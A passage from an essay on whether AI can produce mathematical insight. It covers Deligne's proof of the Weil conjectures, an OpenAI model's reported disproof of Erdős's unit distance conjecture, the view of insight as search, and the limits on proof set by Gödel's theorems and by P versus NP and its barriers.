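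Grothendieck, working with Michael Artin and others, built a new theory called étale cohomology in the early 1960s. Topologists study a space by covering it with small overlapping patches, but in algebraic geometry the available patches are too big to detect the holes. Grothendieck used coverings that lie over the shape instead of inside it, a little like the turns of a spiral staircase over the floor. The way the turns join up reveals the loop in the middle. This required a new definition of what it means to cover a space. Étale cohomology satisfied a version of Lefschetz's theorem and yielded all the Weil conjectures except the one about sizes.

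Grothendieck hoped to derive the last of the Weil conjectures from more general statements, which he called the standard conjectures and never proved. In 1973 his former student Pierre Deligne proved it without them. For a number α belonging to the middle dimension of a shape over a number system with q elements, Deligne first proved an upper bound on the size of α that was too large by a factor of √q. He did this by cutting the shape into a family of slices and adapting a trick that Robert Rankin had used in 1939 in a different subject, modular forms.

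He then applied this weak bound to the shape multiplied by itself k times. In the product, αᵏ replaces α, but the bound still exceeds the conjectured size by only a factor of √q. Taking the k-th root reduces the excess factor for α to q^(1/(2k)). If q is 5, this factor is about 2.24 for k = 1 and about 1.008 for k = 100. Since k can be as large as we like, α cannot exceed the conjectured size, and a symmetry of étale cohomology shows that it cannot be smaller either.

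Nobody could have stated Deligne's argument in 1949, because α belongs to a cohomology group that had not yet been defined. This partly supports the rising sea approach. But Deligne finished the proof by cleverly combining the new theory with an old trick, and Grothendieck's plan to finish it by building more theory did not succeed.

Litt used this history as a guide to the original Riemann hypothesis. Weil's theorem for curves was a *solved analogue*, a version of an open problem that someone has already proved in another setting, with a proof that others may imitate. Litt thought a proof of the original should look like Weil's, but some of Weil's steps made no sense for the ordinary whole numbers. He estimated about a 15% chance that people would make those steps work within ten years. By his account, mathematicians had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis soon after Weil's, but decades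 later they still had only a vague sense of the missing idea.

### A famous problem that existing tools settled

Erdős's unit distance conjecture stood for about 80 years, more than three times as long as the Weil conjectures, before an OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026. To get many pairs of points at distance 1, Erdős used a square grid. A point well inside a large grid has 12 others at distance 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². It has 16 at distance √65, because 65 is both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4². Shrinking the grid turns the most common distance into 1. Finding many unit distances in a grid is therefore a question about sums of two squares, which number theorists understand well.

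The counterexample used more advanced ideas from algebraic number theory, all of which already existed. Bloom explained that nobody had both known these ideas and been determined to refute Erdős. In their essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and the mathematician Kasra Rafi argue that such a person would probably have succeeded. But an equally determined expert working on the Weil conjectures in 1949 would have had no version of Lefschetz's theorem to apply.

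### Other routes to the same theorem

The argument about concepts often combines three claims that need separate evidence:

- a given problem needs new concepts
- machines cannot form such concepts
- machines will form them later than they solve other problems

History is only limited evidence that a problem needs new concepts, because it shows how the problem was solved but not whether untried approaches would also have worked. Bernard Dwork proved one of the Weil conjectures, the existence of the counting formula, in 1960 without étale cohomology, which was not yet available. Sergei Stepanov later found an elementary approach to the case of curves. The first proofs of the prime number theorem, which says roughly how many primes lie below a given number, relied on complex analysis and appeared in 1896. G. H. Hardy thought an elementary proof very unlikely, but Atle Selberg and Erdős found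 one about half a century after the first proofs.

Gowers made a forecast of this kind that we can check. It concerns N points, with every pair joined by a red or a blue link. If N is large enough, some k of the points are all joined to each other in the same colour. An old argument shows that 4ᵏ points are enough. You pick a point, see which colour is more common among its links, and keep only the points it joins in that colour, which are at least half of the others. You then repeat this with the remaining points until you have picked 2k. Each picked point is joined to all the later ones in a single colour, and that colour is the same for at least k of the 2k points. Gowers spent many months trying to replace the 4 with something smaller. He believed a solution was "almost bound to introduce a major new technique", one that used the whole network instead of discarding most of it.

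In 2023 Marcelo Campos, Simon Griffiths, Robert Morris and Julian Sahasrabudhe brought the 4 down to about 3.99. Gowers, who had worked on the problem for months, was right that it would take a new technique, but mostly wrong about what the technique would look like. The proof is elementary and still works by passing from point to point and discarding the rest, with much better rules for choosing. Others have since built on the technique.

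The claim that no search can reach a definition nobody has made also has a logical difficulty. In a formal language most definitions are abbreviations, so replacing each new term with its meaning leaves a proof valid. A program that listed all possible proofs in order of length would eventually reach a proof of any provable theorem, with or without new terms. Definitions make proofs shorter, sometimes enormously so. If we start from an existing term and make 50 definitions in a row, each using the previous one twice, the last one written out in full contains 2⁵⁰ copies of the original term, or about 10¹⁵. The defensible version of the claim is therefore that some proofs are too long to find without the right definitions. What counts as too long depends on who is searching, and a machine can handle far longer proofs than a person can. The Riemann proof fills 17 million lines, and according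 to Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, mathematicians have so far not identified any new type of mathematics in it.

### Can a machine form a concept?

Gangloff (2026) makes the boldest case that machines cannot form new concepts, in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*. He points out that systems such as AlphaEvolve search for a kind of object that the problem already specifies, such as a set with certain properties. Alan Turing, by contrast, had to see in 1936 that a clerk following a rulebook could be modelled as a mathematical object before he could prove anything about computation.

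Gangloff also cites Évariste Galois. By 1824 Niels Abel had shown that no general formula using roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Yet x⁵ − 2 = 0 has a solution that can be written with roots, the fifth root of 2, while x⁵ − x − 1 = 0 has none. Galois explained the difference by attaching to each equation a group, a structure that records how its solutions can change places. A longer list of examples wouldn't have explained it. Gangloff argues that if models only recombine existing material, they can't invent new kinds of object such as groups, however long they search. He concedes that this premise is a conjecture based on the results so far. It is also doubtful for a model that writes Lean, because such a model can define anything the language can express.

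Aggarwal and colleagues tested whether a system could rediscover the concept of homology from basic linear algebra and data on surfaces made of triangles. The system makes conjectures, tries to prove them, and uses the results to decide what to conjecture next. It succeeded, and it picked out the numbers that count holes significantly more often when it had to favour conjectures it could prove. Commercial language models did poorly on a similar task, although all of them had been trained on text about homology.

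This shows that a machine can arrive at an important concept through trial, proof and failure. But the system had help from the researchers. It received edges as data, whereas mathematicians had no firm concept of an edge until Euler's time, as Aggarwal and colleagues note. The researchers also knew which concept they were looking for, so they could tell when the system had found it.

Language models have at least produced links between fields. According to Nature, earlier attempts on one of Erdős's problems had begun by translating it into probability theory. A GPT model solved it in its original terms. Tao said the solution implicitly connected the two subjects, though the model had not pointed this out. TheGPT solution is a small example of the kind of link he had said the Riemann hypothesis might need.

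### Why concepts may come later

Most people who made this argument in 2026 said only that machines had not formed deep concepts yet. Schneier and Rafi expected AI to get there "sooner rather than later". There is good reason to think that forming concepts will take longer than solving problems, because nobody has a quick test for a good definition. Lean can accept or reject a proof in hours, whereas mathematicians find out whether a concept is useful by using it, often for decades. A better idea may look worse at first. Tao's example is Copernicus, whose model of the planets was simpler than Ptolemy's but less accurate until Johannes Kepler improved it. A search that kept only the most accurate theory would have discarded it. Tao doubts that a model can ever be trained to judge ideas the way it is trained to solve problems.

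The record up to the summer of 2026 fits this. In a paper first posted in March, Aggarwal and colleagues wrote that no AI had independently produced a concept as clear and significant as homology or a group. In August, Schneier and Rafi had still not seen an AI develop a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem. But important concepts are hard to recognise when they are new. Most mathematicians took decades after Galois's death in 1832 to appreciate his work. Patel suggested to Tao that even an idea as important as Descartes's coordinates might look like another dull line in a long Lean proof. Tao replied that people could study such a proof one lemma at a time and pick out the unfamiliar steps that are essential to it. Nobody has yet done this for the whole Riemann proof.

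Even if machines are slow to form new concepts, this will delay solutions only to problems that require new concepts. Litt counted the Riemann hypothesis among those problems.

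## The case that insight is a form of search

Litt's forecast and the argument for tireless search both assume that having a new idea is a different activity from trying many things. Some mathematicians and psychologists doubt this. They think people search for ideas too, mostly without noticing, and that a discovery looks like an insight because no one sees the failed attempts. If they are right, open problems differ mainly in how likely a given searcher is to find the ideas needed to solve them.

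### Combining and choosing

In 1908, the mathematician Henri Poincaré described how he had made some of his discoveries. He had spent two weeks trying to prove that functions of a certain type could not exist. Then, during a sleepless night, he felt ideas collide until pairs of them locked together, and by morning he had constructed a family of such functions. Later, as he stepped onto a bus, he realized that the transformations behind them were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. Poincaré concluded that the unconscious mind forms a great many combinations of ideas, and that only those that appeal to a mathematician's sense of beauty reach awareness. He added that the feeling of certainty was sometimes wrong, so he had to check each result afterwards. The process he described is a guided search, although his evidence for it was his memory of his own thinking.

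Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, programmed a similar process. The Logic Theorist, which they wrote with Cliff Shaw in 1956, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, largely by working backwards from each theorem to statements that would imply it. Newell and Simon later proposed that all intelligent problem solving is a search of this kind, guided by rules of thumb about what to try next.

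Simon thought that insight was a form of search too. For *In Search of Insight* (1990), Kaplan and Simon gave people the domino problem with the missing corners. People solved it sooner when the squares were labelled alternately "bread" and "butter" than when the board was blank. Kaplan and Simon took this to mean that solvers search through ways of looking at the problem, and that cues such as these labels affect how soon they reach the useful one, which is the colouring idea on both boards.

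Since 2022, Gowers has led a project at Cambridge on how people find proofs. Textbook proofs often contain a step that seems to come from nowhere. Gowers calls a proof "motivated" if a reader can see how somebody might have thought of each step, and his group wants to write programs that find such proofs. No general method can find proofs efficiently for every theorem, yet mathematicians find many proofs after exploring fairly few dead ends. Gowers infers that they can reach those proofs through moves that are each fairly natural at the time. He wants far less trial and error than benn describes, but he too breaks insight into small choices.

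### How improbable an idea is

A language model gives every possible next word a probability above zero, so it could write any sentence, including the definitions of a theory that nobody has invented. Its search space therefore includes every idea that can be put into words. But an idea may be so improbable that the model would not produce it in the lifetime of the universe. In practice, whether a model finds an idea depends on how probable the idea is for that model.

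We can adapt Gowers's way of measuring hints in binary digits, or bits, so that an idea that comes up once in 2ᵏ tries counts as k bits. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Gowers points out that a hint can be short and still very surprising. "Look for a counterexample" should take one bit, since the only alternative is to look for a proof. Yet when Gowers thought a little about the unit distance problem, it never occurred to him to try to refute the conjecture. If an expert would try a refutation one time in 50, the hint counts as about 5.6 bits for that expert, but only one bit for a searcher who tosses a coin to choose between proof and refutation.

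These differences multiply over a whole proof. If a proof needs five steps and each has a 1-in-50 chance of occurring to the expert, the expert will think of all five about once in 312 million tries. If each has an even chance of occurring to a machine, the machine will need about 32 tries. A proof the machine found by routine work would then seem inspired to the expert. People may also find an idea obvious that a model almost never produces.

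The theory that insight is a form of search risks being impossible to refute, because anyone can describe a discovery as a search afterwards. To make the theory testable, its supporters must estimate how probable an idea was before the discovery. Nobody can measure how often Poincaré would have had the same idea if he had started again in 1880, but researchers can run a model on the same problem many times and count how often the idea appears. This makes the unit distance conjecture an unusually good test.

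### Why the grid seemed nearly best

In the unit distance problem, n points spaced 1 apart in a row give n − 1 pairs at distance 1, and a plain square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid so that a longer, more common distance became 1. If the square of that original distance is a product of t different primes, each one more than a multiple of 4, then a point well inside the grid has 4 · 2ᵗ others at that distance. A squared distance of 65 = 5 × 13 gives 16 such points, and 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17 gives 32.

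But longer distances need a larger grid, because otherwise many of those neighbours fall outside it. On a 16-by-16 grid, distance 5 gives 976 pairs and √65 gives 912, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*. With the best choice of distance, the number of pairs grows like n^(1 + C/log log n), where C can be close to log 2, or about 0.69. The extra part of the exponent, C/log log n, shrinks very slowly, from about 0.13 when n is 10¹⁰⁰ to about 0.05 when n has a million digits.

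Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement does much better than the grid, so the exponent must approach 1 as n grows. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, is about n^(4/3). Mathematicians had good reasons to believe the conjecture. Nobody had improved on the grid in decades, and in 2023 Noga Alon, Matija Bucić and Lisa Sauermann proved that the conjecture is true for almost every other way of measuring distance in the plane.

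On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced arrangements that refute this. For infinitely many n, they have at least n^(1 + δ) unit distances, where δ is a fixed positive number.

### A number system that keeps growing

The model's construction starts from the same grid. We can treat its points as Gaussian integers, which are complex numbers a + bi where a and b are integers. In this system 5 is no longer prime, because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i). Every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 splits into a similar pair of mirror images. To get a number whose distance from zero is √65, you choose one factor from the pair for 5 and one from the pair for 13, and multiply them. Each additional prime of this kind doubles the number of choices.

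The study of larger systems of this kind is called algebraic number theory. If we add √3, for instance, we get numbers of the form a + bi + c√3 + di√3, which have four whole-number coordinates, so the system has degree 4. In a system of degree D, a suitable prime can split into as many as D factors, or D/2 mirror pairs, so t such primes give 2^(Dt/2) choices.

Terence Tao's blog post *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026) gives a rough calculation of why this helps. If the primes are all of size about T, the arrangement needs n ≈ T^(Dt/2) points, and each point has about 2^(Dt/2) = n^(log 2/log T) others at the chosen distance. Erdős kept D at 2 and used more and more primes. The small primes soon run out, so T has to grow, and the gain in the exponent shrinks. The model instead kept the primes fixed and let D grow without limit, so T and the gain stayed the same.

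This only works if numbers in the larger systems don't factor in too many different ways and the points don't become too thinly spread. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved in 1964 that there are endless towers of number systems, each inside the next, in which both problems stay limited. In OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, the original proof, the model used a tower in which a chosen set of primes always splits completely. Each system in the tower forms a grid in many dimensions, and the model projected a bounded piece of that grid onto the plane.

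The original proof did not give a value for δ. A simplified version by the mathematicians who checked it gives about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin, one of them, raised this to 0.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). The blog post *Improving the lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) appeared a day after the announcement, and by early July the record was 0.03583. Sawin also noticed that splitting one prime was enough, whereas the model had used many.

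If we take the growth formulas literally, arrangements with δ = 0.014 overtake Erdős's grid only when n has more than 10²¹ digits. With δ = 0.03583, n still needs about 110 million digits. A computer that placed points and counted distances would never have reached such sizes. Even if it had, it could not have settled the question. People call the result a counterexample, but the conjecture is about growth, so no single finite set of points refutes it. If the model was searching, it was searching through arguments rather than sets of points.

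### What the model tried first

OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* summarizes the model's reasoning, which starts with simple ideas and rejects them one after another. Adding unit-length arrows together in every possible combination gives only about n log n pairs, fewer than the grid. The powers of (3 + 4i)/5 all lie on the unit circle, but they turn out to be the Gaussian integers again. Placing copies of a good arrangement side by side makes the exponent worse. The model then reaches the idea that the best arrangements may need coordinates of enormous algebraic degree. It treats this first as an obstacle and then as a possible source of counterexamples, with the remark "Number fields deserve a closer look."

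Arul Shankar, a number theorist who read the summary, reported that the model spent most of its effort trying to refute the conjecture. He said it moved quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics until it reached the crucial one, and then worked methodically. That resembles Poincaré's account, except that the discarded combinations are written down. But the summary is a rewritten version of the model's output, and Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that no outside expert had seen the original. The summary is therefore weak evidence of how many ideas the model tried or why it turned to number fields.

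Sawin's remarks explain why a search that followed small improvements would have failed. The natural first step is to replace the Gaussian integers with one fixed larger system, but every such system gives exactly Erdős's growth rate. A mathematician who tried degree 4, then 6, then 8 would see no improvement and have no reason to go on. The gain appears only if the degree grows without limit while the primes stay fixed.

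At least one person had thought of letting the degree grow. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields medal in July, had briefly looked for a counterexample using systems of limited degree. He considered increasing the degree, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often comes to nothing. The idea came to him easily enough, but he was unlikely to spend weeks on it without any sign that it would work.

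Tao also breaks the leap into smaller steps. After OpenAI's announcement, people used Anthropic's Mythos model to find a simpler construction, which uses number systems made by adding many square roots. Its exponent, 1 + c/log log log n, still tends to 1, but more slowly than Erdős's. Tao can easily imagine somebody finding this construction first, as a natural modification of the grid, and somebody else later bringing in the Golod–Shafarevich towers. *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent* also beats Erdős's rate, using a different kind of number system. Such routes are easier to see once you know that the conjecture is false, so they may make the original discovery look more probable than it was.

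### Luck, link or both

Both sides of the argument can cite this case. Like Bloom, Understanding AI said that the problem suited AI's patience and wide knowledge. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model had not invented anything "fundamentally new". Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the mathematicians who checked the proof, believes that she and her colleagues would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the model's. But nobody had a reason to bring that group together to look for one.

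Shankar, on the other hand, credited AI models with "original ingenious ideas". The result also led to further mathematics, as people expect an insight to do. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that Bloom and three other mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of the sum-product conjecture, which is roughly that any set of numbers must produce either many different sums or many different products. They found sets of real numbers that produce fewer of both than expected, though the question for whole numbers is still open. The technique of fixing the primes and raising the degree is now called "vertical amplification". Sawin found serious obstacles to using it on two closely related problems, including unit distances in three dimensions.

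The link between the two fields had some precedent. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* lists earlier uses of the same towers in error-correcting codes and in packing spheres in many dimensions, and Wood complained that the model's paper did not properly credit related work. Still, nobody had successfully applied the towers to distances in the plane. If a new link between fields counts as conceptual insight, the model had one, and by OpenAI's account it found that link by trying many ideas and rejecting the failures, which could also be called guided search. I see no contradiction between the two descriptions.

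### Running the search again

Repeated runs can show whether the model was just lucky to find an argument that people had missed for 80 years. After checking the proof, OpenAI gave its model the same problem again with different amounts of time to think. In the company's podcast episode *How a reasoning model cracked an 80-year-old math problem*, a researcher said that the model was right almost 50% of the time when given a lot of time to think. Two different internal models had also produced correct solutions in the original tests. But each run contains a great many smaller tries, so the 50% is the chance that a long search succeeds, and the crucial idea may still be rare at any one point in that search.

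Litt told Scientific American that the model "got lucky", meaning that it had come across one of the few famous problems where experts had overlooked an approach within reach. Repeating this one problem cannot test that claim, which depends on how the same models do on other problems, including those they fail to solve.

Hints offer another way to measure improbability. Understanding AI reports that Xiao Ma, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, got the publicly available GPT-5.5 to refute the conjecture by giving it a small hint. Researchers could measure the value of such a hint by comparing success rates with and without it. A hint that raised the rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2 would be worth about 9 bits.

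Researchers could then try the same test on proofs that seem to need more hints. Gowers's example is Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof, which nearly settled a related Erdős problem about how many different distances n points must produce. He guesses that an expert would need a much longer series of hints to reconstruct it, because it relied on several surprising ideas. A fair test would need a model trained only on texts from before Guth and Katz's work. If the model's success rate rose steadily with more computation and more hints, that would support the idea that insight is a form of search. If it failed regardless of how much computation it used until someone supplied one particular concept, and then succeeded easily, the old division between search and insight would look much more plausible.

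Such tests would still cover only problems that somebody has already stated, where a proof shows that the search has succeeded. Poincaré gave at least as much weight to recognising a good combination that no one had asked for. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how a group of mathematicians used AlphaEvolve in October 2025 to look for complicated structures among the ways of shuffling a deck of cards. AlphaEvolve wrote a program of about 50 lines, and Jordan Ellenberg, one of the group, noticed that it shrank to about five when the number of cards was a power of two. By studying the short version, the mathematicians discovered enormous high-dimensional cubes that people had overlooked for 50 years. AlphaEvolve had produced the cubes while trying to raise a score for something else, and the mathematicians had to recognise them.

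## Problems that may be out of reach for humans and machines alike

If people and machines both find ideas by searching, some problems may defeat every searcher. Logicians and computer scientists have studied how this could happen since the 1930s. There are four main ways:

- The accepted axioms may be too weak to prove or refute the statement. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that such statements exist.
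- The shortest proof may be too long to write down. Gödel showed in 1936 that this can happen too.
- A short proof may exist, but finding it may take too long. Most experts believe that no method can find all short proofs quickly, but nobody has proved it.
- All known methods may fail, with no other in sight. For some problems, theorems rule out whole families of methods, but some other method may still work.

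### Statements that the axioms cannot settle

Mathematicians can derive almost all of their theorems from ZFC, a short list of axioms about sets. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applies to ZFC and to any other consistent system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list. In every such system, some statements have neither a proof nor a refutation.

A proof is a string of symbols, so a number can encode it, and a statement about numbers can also be a statement about proofs. Gödel used this to construct, for a given formal system, a statement G that is true exactly when G has no proof in that system. If G had a proof, a computer could verify it, and that check would amount to a refutation of G, so the system would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, which makes G true. Refuting G would mean proving the false statement that G has a proof,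 so the system cannot refute G either, as long as it proves no false statements of this simple type.

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly determine, for every statement, whether it has a proof. A program that searches through all possible proofs will run forever if the statement has none, and no general rule can tell it when to stop.

G is artificial, but the axioms also fail to settle some questions that mathematicians asked for their own sake. One is the continuum hypothesis, which is that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Gödel showed that the usual axioms, ZFC, cannot refute it, and in 1963 Paul Cohen showed that they cannot prove it. A proof that the axioms cannot settle a question is still a definite result, and a machine could also find one.

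Until it was proved in November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis might have been unprovable too. If it had been false, Lagarias's inequality would have had a checkable counterexample, which would have disproved the hypothesis. So if the hypothesis could be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms, it had to be true.

### Proofs too long to write

Gödel's coding makes it possible to write the statement "this statement has no proof in ZFC with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols" in formal language. If the statement had a proof that short, it would be false, and ZFC could prove this by checking the short proof, so ZFC would contradict itself. The statement is therefore true if ZFC is consistent. ZFC can then prove it by checking each of the finitely many shorter strings, but any proof has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

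The argument in the last paragraph is short because it assumes that ZFC is consistent, which ZFC cannot prove if it is consistent. Adding this assumption as an axiom turns the short argument into a formal proof. Gödel's speed-up theorem of 1936 generalises this. For any computable function f, some theorems have a proof of length n in a suitable stronger system but no proof of length f(n) or less in the original one. New axioms can therefore shorten proofs far more than new definitions can, but mathematicians have to decide whether to trust them.

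Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, call similar statements contrived, but also give a more ordinary example. In 1930 Mojżesz Presburger published a method that determines whether any statement about whole numbers that uses addition but not multiplication is true, such as "every number is either even or odd". Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that any such method needs more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps for some statements of n symbols, where c is a fixed positive number. If c were 0.1, some statement of 100 symbols would need more than 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, a number with 309 digits. The shortest proofs of some true statements are similarly long.

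A proof too long to write would be far longer than even the proof about Pythagorean triples, which has about 2 × 10¹⁴ characters. Nobody has shown that a famous open problem needs such a proof, and there is no general way to find out beforehand.

### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

In March 1956 Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann about proofs that are short enough to write down but may be hard to find. Suppose a machine has to decide whether a statement has a proof of n symbols. Gödel asked how quickly the number of steps must grow with n for the best possible machine working on the hardest statements.

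The machine could try every string, but with an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 symbols, far too many to check. Gödel thought the number of steps might grow only like n or n², where n is the maximum length of the proof. If it grew like n², and we ignore constant factors, a machine that performs a billion steps a second could find a proof of a million symbols in about 17 minutes. Gödel wrote that machines could then replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions. You would choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking about the problem further. Incompleteness would not prevent this, since the machine only has to check proofs up to a fixed length. Von Neumann was seriously ill and died the following February, and no reply is known.

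The Robbins problem shows that a short proof can take a long search to find. The problem, open since the 1930s, was whether three short axioms are enough to define a Boolean algebra, the kind of algebra that describes "and", "or" and "not". A mathematician had reduced it to finding two expressions with a certain property, and in 1996 William McCune's program EQP found them. The final derivation has 13 lines. According to Dean and Naibo, the successful run took eight days and more than 2.6 million attempts to rewrite an expression, after several weeks of failed runs with other settings.

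### What P versus NP asks

Gödel's question became part of the P versus NP problem, which computer scientists formulated in the early 1970s. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program can solve in *polynomial time*, meaning in at most a constant times a fixed power of n steps, such as n² or n³, where n is the length of the input. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, and the question is whether every problem in NP is also in P.

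Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives an example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Suppose you want to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking at only 44,850 pairs, but with three billion users, the number of possible groups has more than 2,200 digits. Nobody knows a method that is efficient for groups of every size.

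The standard example in NP is 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions such as "x or y or not z", each with three parts, and the question is whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies them all. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ choices, and a machine checking a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved that a program can translate any problem in NP into a satisfiability problem in polynomial time. This works because checking a piece of evidence is a series of small logical steps, and a long enough list of conditions can require each step to be correct. A polynomial-time method for 3-SAT would therefore give one for every problem in NP. Problems in NP with this property are called NP-complete, and Fortnow says there are tens of thousands of them.

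Gödel's question of whether a statement has a proof of a given length is NP-complete. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls that when the Millennium Prizes were new, people joked that a proof of P = NP would be worth seven million dollars, because you could use it to solve the other six problems. The joke assumes that the proof would provide a practical method. A method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is also polynomial, but it would need 10³⁰⁰ steps for an input of length 1,000.

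Levin described a program that would find satisfying choices in polynomial time if P = NP. It runs every possible program, giving each a share of the time, and checks their outputs. If any of them does this in polynomial time, Levin's program does too, though perhaps 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times more slowly. No one has proved whether such a program exists.

No single example that can be checked in a finite number of steps could settle P versus NP either way, though one could refute the Riemann hypothesis if it is false. A proof that P = NP would have to show that some program is right and fast on every one of infinitely many inputs, and a proof that P ≠ NP would have to show that every fast program fails on some input, including programs nobody has thought of.

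Most theorists believe that P ≠ NP. Bill Gasarch gives two reasons in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Fortnow. The first is that many people have failed to find a fast method for any NP-complete problem. The second is that a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of NP. Gasarch finds the second more compelling but does not regard either as proof.

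### The hardest cases and the problems people pose

Dean and Naibo use these theorems to argue that AI will not make proof discovery much easier. They treat settling an open question as deciding whether a statement follows from the axioms. That task is impossible in general, and it can take more than exponential time even for statements about addition alone. They argue that no computer we could build would escape these limits. In an exhaustive search, for example, each extra variable doubles the work, so doubling the number of processors allows only one more variable. They conclude that proof discovery will stay hard for machines for the same reason it is hard for people.

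They also examined three computer successes, including the Robbins problem and the Pythagorean triples problem. In each case, finding a single finite object was enough to settle the question, and they classed the methods as brute-force search. They expected AI's influence on mathematics to be "evolutionary rather than revolutionary".

But the theorems Dean and Naibo rely on are about the hardest cases. The theorems show that every method fails or takes too long on some statements, but perhaps not on any that people want to prove. There is a faster way to test whether a number is prime if it has the form 2ᵐ − 1, for example, than there is for large numbers in general. Satisfiability is also hard in general, yet a solver settled the Pythagorean triples problem. Dean and Naibo raise this objection themselves and take it seriously.

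Nobody knows how closely the problems people pose resemble the hardest cases. Mathematicians usually ask questions that grow out of theories they already understand, which may make the answers easier to find. But famous open problems have survived many attempts, so they may be harder than average. In 1974 Rabin guessed that even short statements would be impossible to settle in practice "very often, perhaps even almost always". No theorem supports that estimate for the statements mathematicians choose.

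The results of 2026 count against applying Dean and Naibo's argument to famous problems. Their paper listed the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes among the high-profile questions that computers had not resolved, and AI has since solved both. The argument also applies equally to people and machines, so it gives no reason to expect people to solve a particular problem first.

### Three barriers to a proof

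P versus NP has several known *barriers*, which are theorems showing that a whole family of proof methods cannot solve a problem. The theorems about the hardest cases do not describe this obstacle.

#### Relativization

Diagonalization is one of the oldest methods in complexity theory. To show that extra time lets computers solve more problems, you list all programs that run within some time limit, then define a new problem by running program number k on input k and giving the opposite answer. Every program on the list gets at least one input wrong, so none of them solves the new problem, but a program with somewhat more time can.

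This proof involves running the programs but not analyzing how they work. It would therefore still hold if every program could consult an *oracle*, an imaginary device that instantly answers questions of some fixed type. Proofs with this property are said to relativize.

In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay found one oracle with which P = NP and another with which P ≠ NP. The first oracle solves every problem a program could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, so having evidence to check gives no advantage. The second holds a hidden list of strings, and the problem is to decide whether the list contains any string of length n. If somebody gives you such a string, you can confirm it with one question to the oracle. Without that help, you may have to ask about all 2ⁿ strings. A proof that relativizes would give the same answer with both oracles, so it cannot settle P versus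 NP.

#### Natural proofs

Researchers then turned to *circuits*, networks of "and", "or" and "not" gates. Every polynomial-time program corresponds to a family of circuits of polynomial size, so if some problem in NP needed larger circuits, P ≠ NP would follow. In the 1980s several people proved that small circuits of restricted types cannot compute certain functions. They typically found a measure of complexity that is high for most functions but low for every function that such circuits can compute.

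Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed in 1994 why this strategy probably cannot work for general circuits. They called a proof *natural* if it uses a property that most functions have, that no function with small circuits has, and that a program can test efficiently from a function's full table of values. Such a test would tell random functions apart from all functions with small circuits. But modern cryptography relies on functions that have small circuits and that no efficient test can tell apart from random ones. So if strong cryptography of this kind exists, no natural proof can show that problems in NP need large circuits.

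#### Algebrization

Around 1990, researchers found a method that does not relativize. It replaces logic with arithmetic, turning "x and y" into xy and "not x" into 1 − x. The condition "x and not y" becomes x(1 − y), which is 1 when x is true and y is false, and 0 otherwise. We can also put in other numbers, such as x = 3 and y = 5, which give −12, a value with no meaning in logic. These extra values are useful because two different polynomials of low degree disagree at most points, so a few random checks can expose a false claim about a huge formula.

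In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that this method is not enough either. They let programs consult an oracle that also answers questions about such extra values. The known arguments remain valid with these stronger oracles, but P equals NP with some of the oracles and not with others. A proof that settles P versus NP must therefore use something these arguments lack.

#### How a barrier can guide a search

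Each barrier also provides a quick test for proposed proofs. The oracle that makes P equal to NP is a *control object*, an object that resembles the one under study but for which the conjecture is false. If your proof of P ≠ NP would still work with that oracle, it must contain a mistake, and you can reject it without finding the faulty line. An AI system that generates thousands of proof ideas could use the same test if it can tell which facts about computation each idea depends on.

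Barriers also suggest what a successful proof needs. It has to use details of how computers work that an oracle would disturb, because otherwise it would relativize. It can avoid being natural by using a property that few functions have, or one that is hard to test. In 2010 Ryan Williams combined diagonalization with a new algorithm that analyzed a restricted type of circuit faster than exhaustive search. This proved that such circuits cannot solve every problem in a class much larger than NP. The proof gets past all three barriers, although it is a long way from P ≠ NP. It also shows that a faster algorithm for one task can help prove that another is hard.

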